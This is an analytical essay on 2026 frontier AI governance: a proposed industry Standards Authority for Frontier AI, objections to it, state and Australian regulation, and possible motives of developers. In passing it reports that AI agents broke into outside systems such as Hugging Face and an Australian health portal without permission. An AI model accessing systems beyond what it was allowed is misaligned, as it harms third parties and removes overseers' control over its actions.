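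At first the government seemed interested. Scripps News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a FINRA-like agency for AI that would report to the SEC. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a regulator.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order, which stalled because it lacked support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, instead attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts may be right, since the two executives' opposition could have reduced support within the administration.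 The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three began discussions before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the discussions on 15 September. By 24 September the three had provisionally named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. There were no public reports of a launch by early December.

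Under the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test its members' models itself, which it would have to do to be an inspection body. Some members wanted the authority to add to the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that already tests models, because they doubted that the office had enough resources.

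Its other terms were just as open:

- *Membership.* The working group hadn't settled who could join. It didn't expect to assess Meta or most makers of open models (which anyone can download) in the first round, but could include them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would itself write the test for which models count.
- *Funding.* Hassabis wanted the industry to pay most of the cost of his version. How the three companies would divide the bill for theirs isn't publicly known.
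- *Powers.* Stan notes that nobody has set out how the authority would enforce its standards.
- *Leadership.* The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

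Christiano's candidacy would test the second half of the plan's promise of independence, since Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and rivals could reasonably ask whether OpenAI would be held to the same standard as they are. 李 adds that the working group hadn't yet contacted everyone on its list.

Without the government, the authority would have no overseer and no way to make companies join. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a self-regulator enforces its rules mainly because an overseer would otherwise step in. In the five-developer example, an authority with three members leaves each of them with 19.2 units, less than the 20 they would have without it, yet three companies were apparently ready to start by themselves. They may expect others to follow, or believe that they account for most of the danger themselves. Otherwise, they must expect the authority to be a small burden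 or to bring them some benefit besides their rivals' care.

### Why Zuckerberg, Huang and Gomez object

Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea by telephone in the summer, according to a Politico report cited by Scripps News. His reasons, according to ETV Bharat, were that no single public or private body should govern AI and that each company should take responsibility for making its own products safe.

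This answer depends on each company paying for all the harm its products do. But courts can't make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it, and a company hurt by new laws or public fear after a rival's accident usually has nobody to sue. Zuckerberg did sign the White House accord, under which Meta hires its own auditor, so he refuses inspection only when companies would share it. This makes Meta the clearest example of a hold-out.

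Huang called predictions of disaster irresponsible and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Someone who believes this has little reason to accept premise 1, since developers gain nothing from enforced safety in the race model when the risk is low. Nvidia also sells the chips that developers buy to speed up their work, so Huang would have a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown even if he were unsure about the risk.

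Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails. In a blog post on 13 September, he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. This is premise 5 from the position of a smaller company, whose rivals would write the standards and decide which models they cover, and might use both powers to keep it out of the market.

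Cohere's later conduct supports Gomez's account of his motives. Alongside two of the companies he had accused, it signed the Paris call, which includes a commitment to some independent testing. So Gomez seems to object to an inspector under his rivals' control more than to inspection. But the Paris call requires very little of its signatories, so a company that wanted to avoid strict inspection could also have signed it.

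Senator Bernie Sanders thinks the plan is too weak and wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies had no consensus on what the standards should be, though he also wanted them to work it out with the government. His remark fits the companies' conduct, since all six signatories accepted auditors they could choose, but only three are known to have worked on a common body.

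### What governments may impose

Developers made these choices after a summer of security incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into the Australian health portal. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's wording on unintended hacking to these disclosures. Governments then began to make it less attractive for developers not to delegate inspection.

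In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. He called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. If the state wins, carelessness will become more expensive for every developer. But joining an inspection body would protect a developer from such a lawsuit only if membership helped it prove that it had been careful. The case therefore gives developers a stronger reason to be careful than to join an inspection body.

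California has also gone further than other states towards regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom has speeded up laws that create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them. On 18 November, he published recommendations from a panel of four experts, who want the state to:

- make independent testing of AI models compulsory;
- license auditors and revoke the licences of those that aren't independent or competent enough;
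- consider assigning auditors to developers itself;
- cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
- have the power to order an emergency shutdown when a company won't contain a dangerous system.

Developers haven't volunteered to give anyone the last of these, the power over releases and running systems. The recommendations aren't law, and legislators couldn't begin proposing bills until 7 December.

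Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, companies design and disclose their own risk management, and the state gathers evidence to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Two contributors to that study have since joined AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who proposed that developers accept oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits, works at OpenAI. Their expertise is useful to both sides, but developers now employ some of the people who helped to shape the rules for inspecting them.

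Australia plans stricter rules. On 10 November, its government announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company operating in the country, and proposed a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. On the same day, the government published recommendations from a review of the health portal intrusion and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

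If Australia carries out the plan, developers will face one authority that can punish all of them. It is less clear whether that authority will also inspect them all, because the government hasn't decided what independent evaluation involves or how to protect commercial secrets. It also hasn't set a starting date, the size of the penalties or the threshold for a frontier company. Such a law might make a voluntary inspection body more attractive to developers. A developer that must already open its systems to evaluators gives up less by joining a common inspector, and it might avoid repeated tests if several governments accept that inspector's report.

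More countries may adopt binding oversight. In September, Singapore and over 20 others joined the European Union in calling for it to replace corporate self-regulation (The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*). In the United States, Wiblin (2026) thinks the November elections, in which Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, made a binding law more likely (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). A strong bill might get the 60 senators it needs to reach a vote. But overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Wiblin, who favours regulation, expects that to be hard without weakening the rules. He thinks narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reporting, have a better chance.

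### Four explanations for developers' conduct

The same record fits several motives, and a company can have more than one.

**Solving the safety dilemma.** Developers that want assurance about their rivals should prefer a common inspector to an auditor of their own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially sought a body under federal oversight, which fits this motive. Meta would have found such a body harder to avoid than a private one, so it would have reduced the problem of hold-outs. Altman's quick reply to Amodei also looks like that of a developer willing to accept scrutiny if its rival does.

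The companies' actual concessions fit this explanation less well. Developers learn little about their rivals from embedded evaluators or the accord unless the auditors publish their findings, and Amodei made his commitment without asking for anything in return. He may have hoped that other developers would feel obliged to follow, which is how he thinks a good reputation raises standards. A charter would be stronger evidence if it let the authority share findings with all its members, even in confidence, and penalise a founding member by more than it saved through carelessness, because developers that only wanted to look careful would have little use for either power.

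A company that wanted to forestall regulation would offer inspection when a law seemed likely, keep the inspection weak, and lose interest once the law became unlikely. The accord suits that purpose, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* treats it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. OpenAI announced its four agreements the same week California sued it. But it had promised in September to match Anthropic, so the lawsuit probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision. ITPro reads OpenAI's statement as an admission that political pressure forced it to act, although in the quoted passage OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord.

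Two facts count against this explanation. The three companies kept working on their authority after the White House had stopped pressing for one, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane has asked the government to create formal standards and a regulator. But asking for a law commits the companies to little while the president seems certain to veto it. The new Congress will make the request riskier for them. If OpenAI and Anthropic lobby for a strong bill that has a real chance of passing, it will be hard to argue that they only wanted to avoid a law. It will be good evidence that they did want only that if they cite their own authority as a reason to vote against the bill.

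This explanation already fits Meta's behavior better than the others do. Meta accepted an auditor it can choose and opposed an inspector it can't, even after disclosing an incident of its own. But a company that sincerely believed in separate responsibility would have acted the same way.

Inspection burdens small companies more than large ones, so a large developer might welcome a requirement that hurts its smaller competitors much more than itself. The reported plan doesn't obviously do this, because the founders would at first inspect mainly themselves. Hassabis also wanted open-source representatives on the staff, which suggests that he wasn't trying to exclude open-source developers.

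Gomez's suspicion could still turn out to be right. The authority would decide which models count as frontier models and could lower the threshold later. Even a company outside the authority might lose business if large customers began to insist on the authority's certificate. The rules should be fairly strong evidence either way. Fees in proportion to revenue, an exemption for less capable models and votes for outsiders on the threshold would all weaken the founders' advantage, so a founder's opposition to them would suggest that it wanted to keep that advantage.

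**Regaining trust.** After suffering the worst of the summer's incidents, OpenAI gave four evaluators access to alignment and monitoring, the areas in which the public had seen it fail. Altman has said that people get very scared when they suspect someone in the industry might not do the right thing. A wish to regain trust would also explain why the companies have favoured published reports over penalties. A former participant in the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, doubts that such organisations always solve anything. According to 李, this person thinks companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body in response to public worry.

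Google's conduct is harder to explain by trust. Hassabis proposed the common body, but Google isn't among the three signatories whose incidents Infosecurity Magazine lists. Google may fear that its rivals' accidents will damage its own reputation, as chemical companies feared after Bhopal. Goodfire's help with debugging is valuable to OpenAI even if nobody outside hears about it, so a wish for publicity doesn't fully explain OpenAI's access either.

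How a company handles unflattering findings will be the best evidence of whether it wants its mistakes found or mainly wants to look trustworthy. A company that mainly wants to look trustworthy has reason to let evaluators publish good results promptly and to delay bad ones, or to let the contracts lapse once newspapers lose interest. One that wants its mistakes found would renew an evaluator's contract after a damaging report. OpenAI's first four assessments may show which kind of company it is, provided that the evaluators can say publicly when OpenAI has cut something out.
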